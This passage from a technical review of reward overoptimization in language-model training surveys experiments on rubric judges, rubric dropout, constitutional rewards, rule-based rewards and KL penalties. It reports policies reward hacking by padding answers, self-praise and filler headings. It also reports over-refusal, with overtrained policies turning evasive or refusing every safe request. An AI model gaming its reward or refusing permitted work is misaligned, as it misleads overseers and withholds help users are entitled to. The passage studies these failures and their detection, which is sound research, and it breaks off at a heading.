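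Other measurements show that quality stopped improving under the weak judge. In medicine, the reward from the reference judges rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the training judge's reward kept climbing. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the policy on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, using GPT-4.1 as the grader. Under the weak judge, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They put this loss at 25% of the earlier gain, but the scores in their table give 19%. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

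Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine under the weak judge. Their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between settings could be due to chance. The rise under the weak judge is harder to attribute to chance, because it appeared in both subjects and at all three sizes.

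### How the judges went wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 false passes and had language models describe and sort the reasons for them. In 36.0% of cases, the judge passed a response that met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the judge credited a claim that the response never stated, or one that lacked a required explanation. In the other 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea, or merely the right topic, in place of the specific claim.

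The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. The policy seems to have produced more of what had misled the judge from the start, rather than switching to new ways of misleading it. By contrast, the agents in the traffic simulation of Pan and colleagues abruptly switched strategies.

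All these counts depend on the reference judges being correct. To check the judges, the researchers compared each one's verdicts with those of medical and science experts on about 3,200 response-criterion pairs per subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying passes and fails and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
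| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three reference judges | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

The reference judges matched the experts about as well as the strong training judge did. The training judge may therefore sometimes be right when the reference judges reject its verdicts, so the 15–21% rate in medicine could include some real improvements. The weak judge trailed by only 4 to 6 points, which seems small compared with its effect on training. But the experts graded ordinary responses from older models, and nobody compared the judges with experts on responses from the trained policies.

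Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that requires no reference judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions, have it write ten responses per prompt, and measure how much less likely those responses are under the policy, per token, when the rubric is removed. This difference, the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to write the same way without the rubric as with it. The gap followed the reference reward closely in all four main runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the strong judge, it kept shrinking to the end of training. Under the weak judge, it levelled off or widened partway through. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the reference reward's peak. The training judge's reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it gave no useful signal to stop. The gap's practical benefit was small, however, because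 the reference reward fell only slightly after its peak. In the weak-judge medical runs, stopping at the training judge's peak would have lost between 0.45% and 1.81% of the best reference reward, compared with at most 0.13% when using the gap.

In medicine, the reference judges gave the untrained policy a score of 0.75 when its instructions included the rubric. Without the rubric, training against the weak judge never raised its score above 0.38. The policy could already write most of what the rubrics rewarded, so a large part of its task in training was to learn what to include.

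### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge that applies every criterion correctly can still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the original model on 500 prompts. The three reference judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged without them.

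| Average rating without a rubric (1 to 7) | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The same models gave both sets of verdicts, so the reversal must come from what they were asked to judge. The instructions for judging without a rubric penalized the kind of answer that the rubrics encouraged. They asked for separate scores on conciseness and relevance, called for special attention to false claims, and specified that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. These standards are reasonable for medical advice, but a judge with different instructions might have preferred the original model less often.

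Training with a stronger judge reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by about 2.3 points after training with the weak judge and by about 1 point with the strong one. In science, it fell by about 1.7 and 0.3 points, respectively.

The proposed cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group. The imbalance is understandable because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could mislead. During training, the policy's share of the available inclusion weight rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the avoidance weight fell from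 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts across eight checkpoints. When an answer met more inclusion criteria than usual for its prompt, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of incorrect claims was almost uncorrelated with the number of inclusion criteria met (−0.01), so these answers seem to contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims. But length, claims and rubric scores all changed during training, and anything else that changed with them could produce the same correlations. A direct test would be to train policies on rubrics that differ only in the balance between inclusion and avoidance, which they suggest as future work.

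HealthBench does not settle the matter, because it also uses rubrics, with 76.1% of their weight on inclusion, and so can miss the same flaws as a rubric-based reward. The policy trained with the strong judge improved its HealthBench score by nearly half, but the judges without rubrics rated its answers to the same prompts slightly worse overall than the original model's, at 4.41 against 4.64.

One response is to look for gaps in the rubric before training begins. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes simulating how a policy might exploit a rubric, then repairing the rubric to detect the resulting defects. The argument for doing this in advance is that rubrics revised during training adapt only to behaviour the policy has already shown.

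### Errors among the best responses

A rubric may also separate bad answers from good ones but not good ones from excellent ones, as the tie between the two medical answers illustrates. The best-of-n identity shows that selection depends more on the highest-scoring responses as n increases. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

Let u be a response's rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and let β be the strength of the KL penalty. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(u/β). With Q(u) as the mean true value at rank u, the policy's expected true value is

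V = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · e^(u/β) du / ∫₀¹ e^(u/β) du

At β = 0.1, the policy has moved only 1.3 nats from the reference policy, but 63% of its responses come from the top tenth by proxy reward and fewer than one in 10,000 come from the bottom tenth. If true value is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, reversing the order of responses within the top tenth lowers expected value about 8,000 times as much as doing so within the bottom tenth. The reversal at the top still lowers expected value only from 0.90 to 0.89, because every response in the top tenth is good. Losses are large when the reward gives top scores to poor responses.

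Zhang and colleagues tested how well rubrics rank good answers by comparing them with GPT-4.1's preferences. Rubrics written from the prompt alone agreed with GPT-4.1 on 66.2% of pairs of answers from a weaker model and 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as wrong, so the second figure may be low because the rubrics scored many pairs equally, not because they ranked answers worse than guessing would.

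The remedy is to show a language model the two highest-scoring answers and have it revise the rubric to tell them apart. For the diagnosis prompt, the revised rubric had twelve criteria worth 27 points, including one for the urgent scan. The first answer then earned 25 points and the second 22, for rewards of 0.93 and 0.81. After four rounds of revision with answers from 16 models, accuracy on the stronger pairs rose from 40.3% to 47.9%.

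Training against the revised rubrics also produced better policies. In medicine, the policy's win rate against a fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B, rose from 21.7% with the initial rubrics to 34.4% with the revised ones. In finance, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, revising the rubrics delayed overoptimization but did not prevent it. Policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly, while those trained on the revised rubrics declined only in the late stages.

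GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won, so the policies may partly have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench scores also rose from 0.300 to 0.351, which suggests that this doesn't fully explain the wins. Revision could also worsen the rubrics' imbalance towards rewarding inclusion, since two of the three requirements it added to the diagnosis rubric reward mentioning something more.

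### Rubric dropout

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a clear rise and fall under a rubric reward. They trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each policy's responses to prompts from other benchmarks.

On the hard part of HealthBench, both scores of the 8-billion-parameter policy rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. The science policy's gold score fell much further, from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. By then its responses were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

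Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias in the gold judge would shift its whole curve up or down but couldn't make it fall while the proxy score rose. A bias that grows as the responses change could, and their experiment doesn't rule one out. But such a bias is unlikely to explain the larger decline, because the science responses did get worse.

One countermeasure, rubric dropout, removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every training step, keeping at least three. The same reduced rubric applies to all 16 responses to a prompt, so their rewards remain comparable. The judge grades every criterion in a single call, so dropout requires no extra judge calls. The effect is loosely like training against an ensemble of reward models.

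Suppose one response leads its group by 6 points because it alone meets a criterion of weight 6, and another leads by 6 points because it alone meets six criteria of weight 1. If each criterion independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both lead by 3 points on average. But the first response's lead is either 0 or 6, with a standard deviation of 3, while the second's has a standard deviation of about 1.2. Noisy rewards slow learning, so dropout should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion more than it slows broad improvement. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism. A trick that satisfies one criterion still raises the reward whenever that criterion is kept.

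This table gives the average gold score between steps 400 and 600, after the peak:

| Policy size | Subject | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | Medicine | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% |
| 8 billion | Science | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | Medicine | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| 4 billion | Science | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Medicine | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
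| 1.7 billion | Science | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Every figure in the table comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated one setting, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout, the average fell from 26.2% to 23.1%, which is no better than the result without dropout. The gains in medicine, which range from 0 to 3 points, could therefore be chance. The gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest science policy are less likely to be chance, especially since both dropout rates produced them.

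Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once, so dropping one copy still leaves another. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. With two copies and a dropout rate of 50%, ordinary dropout removes the requirement a quarter of the time, because it drops each copy independently, while block dropout removes it half of the time. The reported gains over ordinary dropout ranged from 0.8 to 2.8 points across the six combinations of policy size and subject. The largest gain was again for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but it comes from the later of two pairs of runs. In the earlier pair, block dropout scored 1.1 points lower than ordinary dropout.

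Both forms of dropout slow the decline without stopping it. With 50% dropout, the gold score of the largest science policy still fell 16.4 points from its peak of 69.8%. Stopping near step 200, with or without dropout, would have preserved far more quality than dropout alone did. Dropout is most useful to a developer who has to keep training without knowing when the gold score peaks.

In medicine, dropout rates between 20% and 50% matched or beat no dropout at the largest size, while 60% did slightly worse, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses to the same prompt differ. Its average gold score was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary reward. They suggest that the extra weight falls on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit, but a difference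 this small in a single run is weak evidence.

### Which biases a policy finds first

A real judge has many biases at once, which makes it difficult to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by adding a known bias to a judge. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is

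R = clean score + α · b

The clean score is a judge's ordinary rubric score. The variable b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. The features were particular words, friendly closing phrases, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part layout. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each feature on two datasets, HealthBench and the instruction-following dataset VerInstruct.

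Reward hacking occurred in six of the eight runs. The researchers marked its start as the step when the reward had diverged from the clean score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

| Dataset | Feature with a bonus | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Friendly closing | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
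| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good responses in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. For example, if 20% of good responses and 10% of poor ones had the feature, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio would be 2.25. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common among poor responses. On each dataset, hacking began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good responses that contain it, so the policy finds the bonus sooner.

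Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule. The odds ratio also doesn't measure how often the feature appears, and a policy can't get extra reward for a feature it never writes. Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no hacking because the feature was rare, and that longer training might have led to hacking in those runs too.

With a bonus for self-praise, hacking began only after more than 450 training steps, so a developer who stopped checking at step 400 would have missed it. Self-praise also did the most damage on both datasets. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training on the clean score alone, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. It scored 43.2 with a bonus for friendly closings and 44.4 with a bonus for particular words, so those biases removed much of the improvement but left the policy no worse than before training.

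Once a policy has found a bias, it seems to exploit it faster when the favored feature is easier to produce. When asked directly, the policy produced the three-part layout in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The layout also spread most slowly after onset. Both patterns held in the runs that the researchers repeated with α set to 0.3 or 1.0.

A bonus of 0.5 is probably larger than most biases in real judges, so the onset steps shouldn't be read as forecasts. The clean score leaves out the added bonus but still includes the biases of the language model that produces it, Qwen3.5-27B.

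Because the onset of hacking is known, CHERRL can also test methods for detecting it. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches training logs for changes between early and late responses, without access to the clean score. Its estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor, which examined each checkpoint separately, missed the hacking in three runs. A friendly closing or a tidy layout can look good in a single response, and the pattern becomes visible only when the same feature spreads from one checkpoint to the next.

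## Constitutions and classifiers as the optimized signal

Policies can also overoptimize a constitution, a set of written principles that apply to every prompt. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, used such principles to replace human judgements about which responses are harmful. The policy optimized a reward model that had learned from another language model's interpretation of the principles. It could therefore exploit errors in that interpretation even if the text stayed the same.

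### From principles to a reward

Bai and colleagues wanted a policy that would decline harmful requests and explain why, to avoid the evasiveness of Anthropic's earlier chat assistants. They took a model trained only to be helpful and had it answer prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. The model then critiqued and rewrote its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a randomly drawn principle. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers to produce the reference policy.

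The next stage follows the usual steps for building a reward model, except that a language model makes the comparisons. The reference policy writes two responses to a prompt. A separate feedback model receives them as options A and B, along with one of 16 principles, and assigns a probability to each option. These probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B, become the label. The reward model is trained on 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and the policy is then optimized against it with reinforcement learning.

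Crowdworkers compared 52-billion-parameter models and found these policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained only on human labels. They were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive reply when both were equally harmless, so part of the advantage reflects the new policies' willingness to engage.

### What overtrained policies did

With too much training, the policies became overly harsh towards users who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy correctly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk. A measure of harmfulness would probably miss this problem, because the reassurance is out of place but not obviously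 harmful.

Bai and colleagues describe this as Goodharting, but they don't report when it began, how many responses it affected, or which part of the process was at fault. The principles might have failed to discourage excessive reassurance, or the feedback model might have misinterpreted them. The reward model could also have generalized badly from sensible judgments. For example, one principle favours the response that a polite and friendly person would give. If warm responses usually beat cold ones in the comparisons, a reward model could learn to give a higher score for every added phrase of comfort.

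To separate these explanations, one could show the feedback model the principles along with an early and a late response to the same prompt. If it preferred the early response, the reward model had probably failed to reproduce the feedback model's preferences. If it preferred the late one, the problem would be in the principles or in how the feedback model applied them.

The paper's remedies address several of these possible faults. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or excessive reactions, which seemed to improve the responses. They also found that drawing from 16 principles made the reward model's scores more robust than using one principle for every label. Both judgements are based on reading samples, without a measured before-and-after comparison.

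### Soft labels and clamped probabilities

The researchers also changed how much confidence the labels expressed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label that gives the preferred response probability p fits best when its score is higher by log[p/(1 − p)]:

| Probability in the label | Best-fitting difference in score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 1.4 |
| 99% | 4.6 |
| 100% | no finite limit |

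A hard label always assigns the preferred response a probability of 100%, so training keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart even when the choice was close. Soft labels, which use the feedback model's probabilities, gave much better results. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated, meaning the model was right about as often as its confidence implied.

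Soft labels stopped working when the feedback model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. The reasoning usually named the better option, so the final probability was close to 0 or 1 however difficult the choice was. For these labels only, the researchers clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest endpoint. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, policies learned to give more extreme responses.

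The narrower clamp discards most of the information about confidence, since 65% and 99% both become 60%. It may have helped partly by weakening the optimization. In the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, dividing every difference in reward by some factor has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by it. Going from 4.6 to 0.4 would be like making the penalty about 11 times as strong. The clamp also applied only to harmlessness, so it may have given helpfulness more influence on the combined reward. The researchers did not test either explanation.

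### Broad and specific principles

If errors of interpretation cause overoptimization, more specific principles might seem safer because they leave less to interpret. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compared a specific constitution with a broad one. The specific constitution had four principles for each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. The broad one had nine versions of the idea that a response should be best for humanity.

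The cleanest comparison used reward models of up to 175 billion parameters, trained on the same questions and pairs of responses so that only the principles differed. On tests of the targeted traits, the model trained with specific principles was somewhat better on average. The model trained with broad principles did nearly as well on some traits but poorly on insistence on a personal identity, where it chose the safer answer only about 60% of the time. It did better than the specific model on ordinary harmfulness, which neither constitution targeted. Specific wording improved control over the behaviour it named, but broad wording generalized further. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis of AI constitutions, also treats generality as a trade-off.

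Broad principles work only if the model can interpret them. On the trait tests, they seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters, where they did much better than at 52 billion. Smaller reward models could still detect ordinary harmfulness fairly well. Training on synthetic data may also harm small models. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) cites earlier work in which constitutional training caused an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to collapse.

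Kundu and colleagues warn that a broad principle must be interpreted by the model, and that the interpretation may depend on language, culture and era. A policy trained on such a principle could appear robustly harmless and still fail unpredictably.

### Five hundred steps against a constitution

Kundu and colleagues also measured what happened as training continued. They trained three policies for 500 steps, each with a different reward model, from the same starting model, which was already trained to be helpful. The first reward model was trained only on the broad principles, and the second on the broad principles and an equal number of human comparisons of helpfulness. The third was trained with the regular method from 2022, which also includes human helpfulness data.

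The policy trained without helpfulness data was at its best after about 250 steps and then became evasive. On one test question, a choice between immortality and limitless power, it chose immortality before this training and again at step 100, with more caveats. By step 250 it declined to choose. At step 500 it said it was not designed to advise on such matters, recommended family, friends or mental health professionals, and offered counselling resources.

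Whether this run counts as overoptimization depends on the gold reward. Crowdworkers rated the policy as less and less helpful over the 500 steps. They rated it as harmless as the regular constitutional policy at step 250, but less harmless by step 500, because their instructions penalized evasion when both responses were harmless. The policy's score from a model that predicts harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4 fell steadily throughout training and was the lowest of the three policies, so that score alone gave developers no reason to stop.

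The likely cause is a narrow set of training comparisons. All the questions used to train the broad reward model concerned potentially dangerous traits in AI systems, and a good answer to such a question often disclaims any desires. But half of the prompts used in reinforcement learning were ordinary requests for help, and another quarter tried to elicit conventional harms. The reward model had no training comparisons for either kind of prompt, so nothing in its training comparisons would have taught it to score helpfulness highly, even though a reasonable person might think that helping people is good for humanity.

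Adding the human comparisons of helpfulness prevented the evasiveness. Over the same 500 steps, the resulting policy became more helpful and more harmless, and ended nearly level with the regular constitutional policy on both measures. The experiment doesn't show how it would have behaved with longer training. It also doesn't show whether broad or specific principles withstand more optimization, because none of the three policies was trained against the reward model built from trait-specific principles.

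These curves are from 2023, and developers do not appear to have published a comparable curve for a constitution in 2025 or 2026. The newer rubric experiments are the closest substitute, but they use prompt-specific criteria and usually use the judge's verdict directly as the reward.

### Rules graded during training

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a language model grade each response against detailed rules during reinforcement learning. This removed one stage of interpretation, because they didn't first train a reward model to imitate the verdicts. The rules consist of yes-or-no statements, such as that a response contains a short apology or that it judges the user. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call such criteria atomic in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*.

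The grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. If φᵢ is that probability for statement i and wᵢ is its weight, the total reward is

R = (score from a helpfulness reward model) + Σ wᵢφᵢ

The sum also includes probabilities for broader classes, such as an ideal response or one with disallowed content. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights on synthetic responses whose correct order followed from the rules, aiming for each better response to score at least one point above a worse one. The strength of the rules therefore depends on the size of the error they have to correct. For example, if the helpfulness reward model gives a polite refusal 1 point and dangerous instructions 2.5 points, the rules need to favour the refusal by at least 2.5 points.

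An early failure shows the risk of learning a reward from comparisons. The researchers first trained a reward model on data that included human safety labels, and the resulting policy got a perfect safety score but refused every safe request in their evaluation. Among the labelled examples of requests that the policy should have answered, only a third included a refusal as a bad response, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost the same as helpful answers. The safety labels caused this failure even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

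The researchers corrected the data by adding bad refusals and trained a new policy for comparison. Members of the team then judged responses from the largest policies without knowing which policy had written them:

| Safety signal | Responses without disallowed content | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Corrected human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

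The rules gave a better balance, but the policy trained on human labels was still the safest. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, a moderation classifier found no disallowed content in 99.0% of its responses, compared with 95.9% for the policy trained with rules and 73.7% for the one trained only for helpfulness.

Grading responses directly against the rules doesn't remove the grader's errors. The largest grader correctly judged 93.6% of the statements in a hand-labelled set, and the smallest only 43.8%. Training with small graders mainly encouraged refusals. Larger graders reduced needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same.

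Mu and colleagues also tried setting the rules' weights by hand and then multiplying them by ten, a setting they call overoptimized. For a medium-sized policy, the share of responses without disallowed content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, while the share of safe requests answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. The fall is small enough to be chance. (One table in the paper appears to swap these two column headings, so these figures follow the paper's text.) Increasing the rules' weights also differs from training for longer. The main results average five checkpoints near the end of training, so they can't show an earlier peak.

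### Classifiers and repeated sampling

Suppose 30% of a policy's responses are right, and a classifier used as a pass-or-fail filter passes 90% of right responses and 10% of wrong ones. If the developer samples until a response passes, that response will be right 79% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't lower this figure, because the developer accepts the first response that passes instead of picking the one with the highest score.

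The result is much worse on a hard prompt. If only 1% of responses are right, just 8% of those that pass the same classifier are right. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by increasing the share of wrong responses that pass. Similarly, a wide enough search against a safety classifier may find harmful content that the classifier wrongly accepts.

### How many images one trained sample is worth

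Image generators can be used to test learned scorers outside language. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) cites four studies reporting that a proxy reward can rise while image quality falls. Its own experiments compare best-of-n with a finished reinforcement learning policy on whether images match their prompts. They do not test for this divergence and include no curve over training steps.

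The reference policy was Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The optimized version had been trained on GenEval, an automatic check that uses an object detector to verify objects, counts, colours and positions. This training had raised its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. To measure the gain on new prompts, Bhatnagar wrote 398 prompts in the same style and generated at least 32 images for each with both models. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges, a vision-language model that answers questions about images and a detector similar to the training reward.

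The exchange rate is the smallest n at which best-of-n sampling from the reference policy is as accurate as one image from the trained policy. It depends on the prompts and on the picker, which scores the n images and selects one. A perfect picker selects a correct image whenever the sample contains one. The practical picker was a vision-language model from a different family than the judge.

| Prompts | Picker | Samples worth one trained image |
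|---|---|---|
| All | Perfect | 7.5 |
| All | Vision-language model | more than 32 |
| Without positions | Perfect | about 4 |
| Without positions | Vision-language model | about 16 |
| With positions | Perfect | more than 32 |

About a fifth of the prompts specified a position, such as one object to the left of another. For 52% of these prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the reference policy, while a single image from the trained policy was correct for 92%. If these prompts were all equally hard, the reference policy would get about 9% of individual images right and would need about 28 images per prompt to reach 92%. It would need more in practice because some prompts are harder than others.

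Training mostly made the reference policy's rare successes common. In 128 attempts per prompt, the trained policy solved 20 prompts that the reference policy never solved, while the reference policy solved three that the trained policy never solved. With 1,024 attempts, the reference policy solved half of the 20 it had missed.

### When the judge resembles the scorer

Best-of-16 with the practical picker was 9.3 percentage points less accurate than one image from the trained policy. Bhatnagar had chosen this comparison as the study's main test before generating the test images. The two judges disagreed about the gap, so people checked one image from each method for every prompt.

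On those 796 images, people found a gap of 5.5 points. The detector judge measured a gap almost twice as large, and the vision-language judge measured none. The detector judge, which resembled the reward used in training, wrongly rejected more of the reference policy's correct images than of the trained policy's. The vision-language judge, which resembled the picker, accepted more of the picker's mistakes. Each judge's errors therefore favoured the method that had optimized a similar scorer, even though no judge was the same model as the scorer.

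A second human check on new images found a gap of 6.5 points. Using a picker almost five times larger reduced the gap to 2.3 points, though some of this may be chance. Bhatnagar recommends that people check the images a picker selects, because a judge that is accurate on random images can still share the picker's errors on the selected ones.

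## What a KL penalty buys

A learned reward tends to be most accurate on responses like those in its training data, so developers usually add a KL penalty to keep the policy near the reference policy. The penalty limits how far the policy can change in response to the reward model's errors, but it doesn't correct them. How much this helps depends on the kind of error.

### The objective and its optimum

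With a penalty of strength β, training maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E is the average over responses y from the policy π. (This β is not the constant in the formulas of Gao and colleagues.) In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training code often estimates the KL divergence token by token. At each token, it subtracts β times the difference between the log probabilities that the two policies give that token. The reward model's score usually comes only at the end of the response. With β = 0.1, a token with a probability of 50% under the policy and 10% under the reference policy costs 0.16 points.

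The best policy under this objective is the one that direct alignment algorithms start from. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it by writing J as a sum over responses and adding a Lagrange multiplier μ, which enforces the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

r(y) − β · (log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + μ = 0

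Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by an exponential function of its reward. If one response scores Δ points more than another, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds between them by e^(Δ/β).

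Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a better answer 9% of the time and a worthless trick 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 3.

| Policy | Ordinary | Better | Trick | Average proxy reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.12 | 0 |
| β = 2 | 82% | 14% | 4% | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| β = 1 | 67% | 18% | 15% | 0.63 | 0.33 |
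| β = 0.5 | 16% | 12% | 72% | 2.28 | 2.84 |

As the penalty weakens, better answers first become more common and then less common, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The exponential factor is the same for the trick's 3 undeserved points as for 3 points of real quality. A strong penalty keeps the trick rare but also prevents most of the possible improvement.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the optimum as the result of updating a belief. The reference policy is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of each response, and π* is the posterior. Rearranging the objective shows why training moves the policy towards this posterior:

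J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, so maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the KL divergence from π*. Statisticians call this variational inference, which means finding the closest available approximation to a posterior. The coefficient β sets how much weight the evidence gets, and halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence twice.

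This reading explains why the penalty helps even when the reward has no errors. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if many others are nearly as good. If one joke scores 1.00 and fifty others score 0.99, that policy produces the first joke every time. With a penalty of β = 0.1, the first joke's odds against each of the others rise by only 11%. Korbak and colleagues call the loss of variety distribution collapse and point out that a perfect reward would not prevent it. They cite cases in translation, summarization, dialogue and code where optimized models became less fluent and more repetitive.

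The Bayesian view also distinguishes between a posterior that is a bad target because the reward is wrong and training that fails to reach a good target. A better training algorithm helps only with the second problem. If the reward is wrong, it brings the policy closer to the wrong posterior. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing β. The account also doesn't explain why the average proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to √KL during training, a pattern Bai and colleagues had found with Anthropic's early assistants.

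### Penalties, budgets and early stopping

Developers can limit how far a policy moves in several ways that are easy to confuse. A KL penalty lowers the reward in proportion to the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, while a KL budget sets a maximum divergence. Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and ends training when the divergence reaches some value. PPO also limits each update, but relative to a recent version of the policy, not the reference policy.

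For any KL budget that restricts the policy, some penalty coefficient β gives the same optimum. Penalties and budgets differ when the policy finds a trick that the developer didn't anticipate. Suppose the reference policy would produce the trick once in 500 million responses, and the trick adds 5 points of reward. Using it every time gives a KL divergence of about 20 nats. With β = 0.1, the penalty subtracts only 2 points, so the penalized optimum uses the trick almost always. A budget of 10 nats would limit the trick to slightly more than half of responses. To get the same protection from a penalty, the developer would have to know in advance how much reward the trick would add. Some training code therefore adjusts β during the run to keep the KL divergence near a target, which makes the penalty act more like a budget.

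PPO's limit on each update gives much weaker protection over a long run than a KL penalty does, because small updates can add up. If each of 100 updates moves the policy 0.01 nats in the same direction, √KL grows by 0.1 per update and reaches 10, so the total KL is 100 nats. Liu and colleagues describe the KL penalty as part of the training objective and PPO's limit as a way to keep training stable.

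### A sweep of penalty strengths

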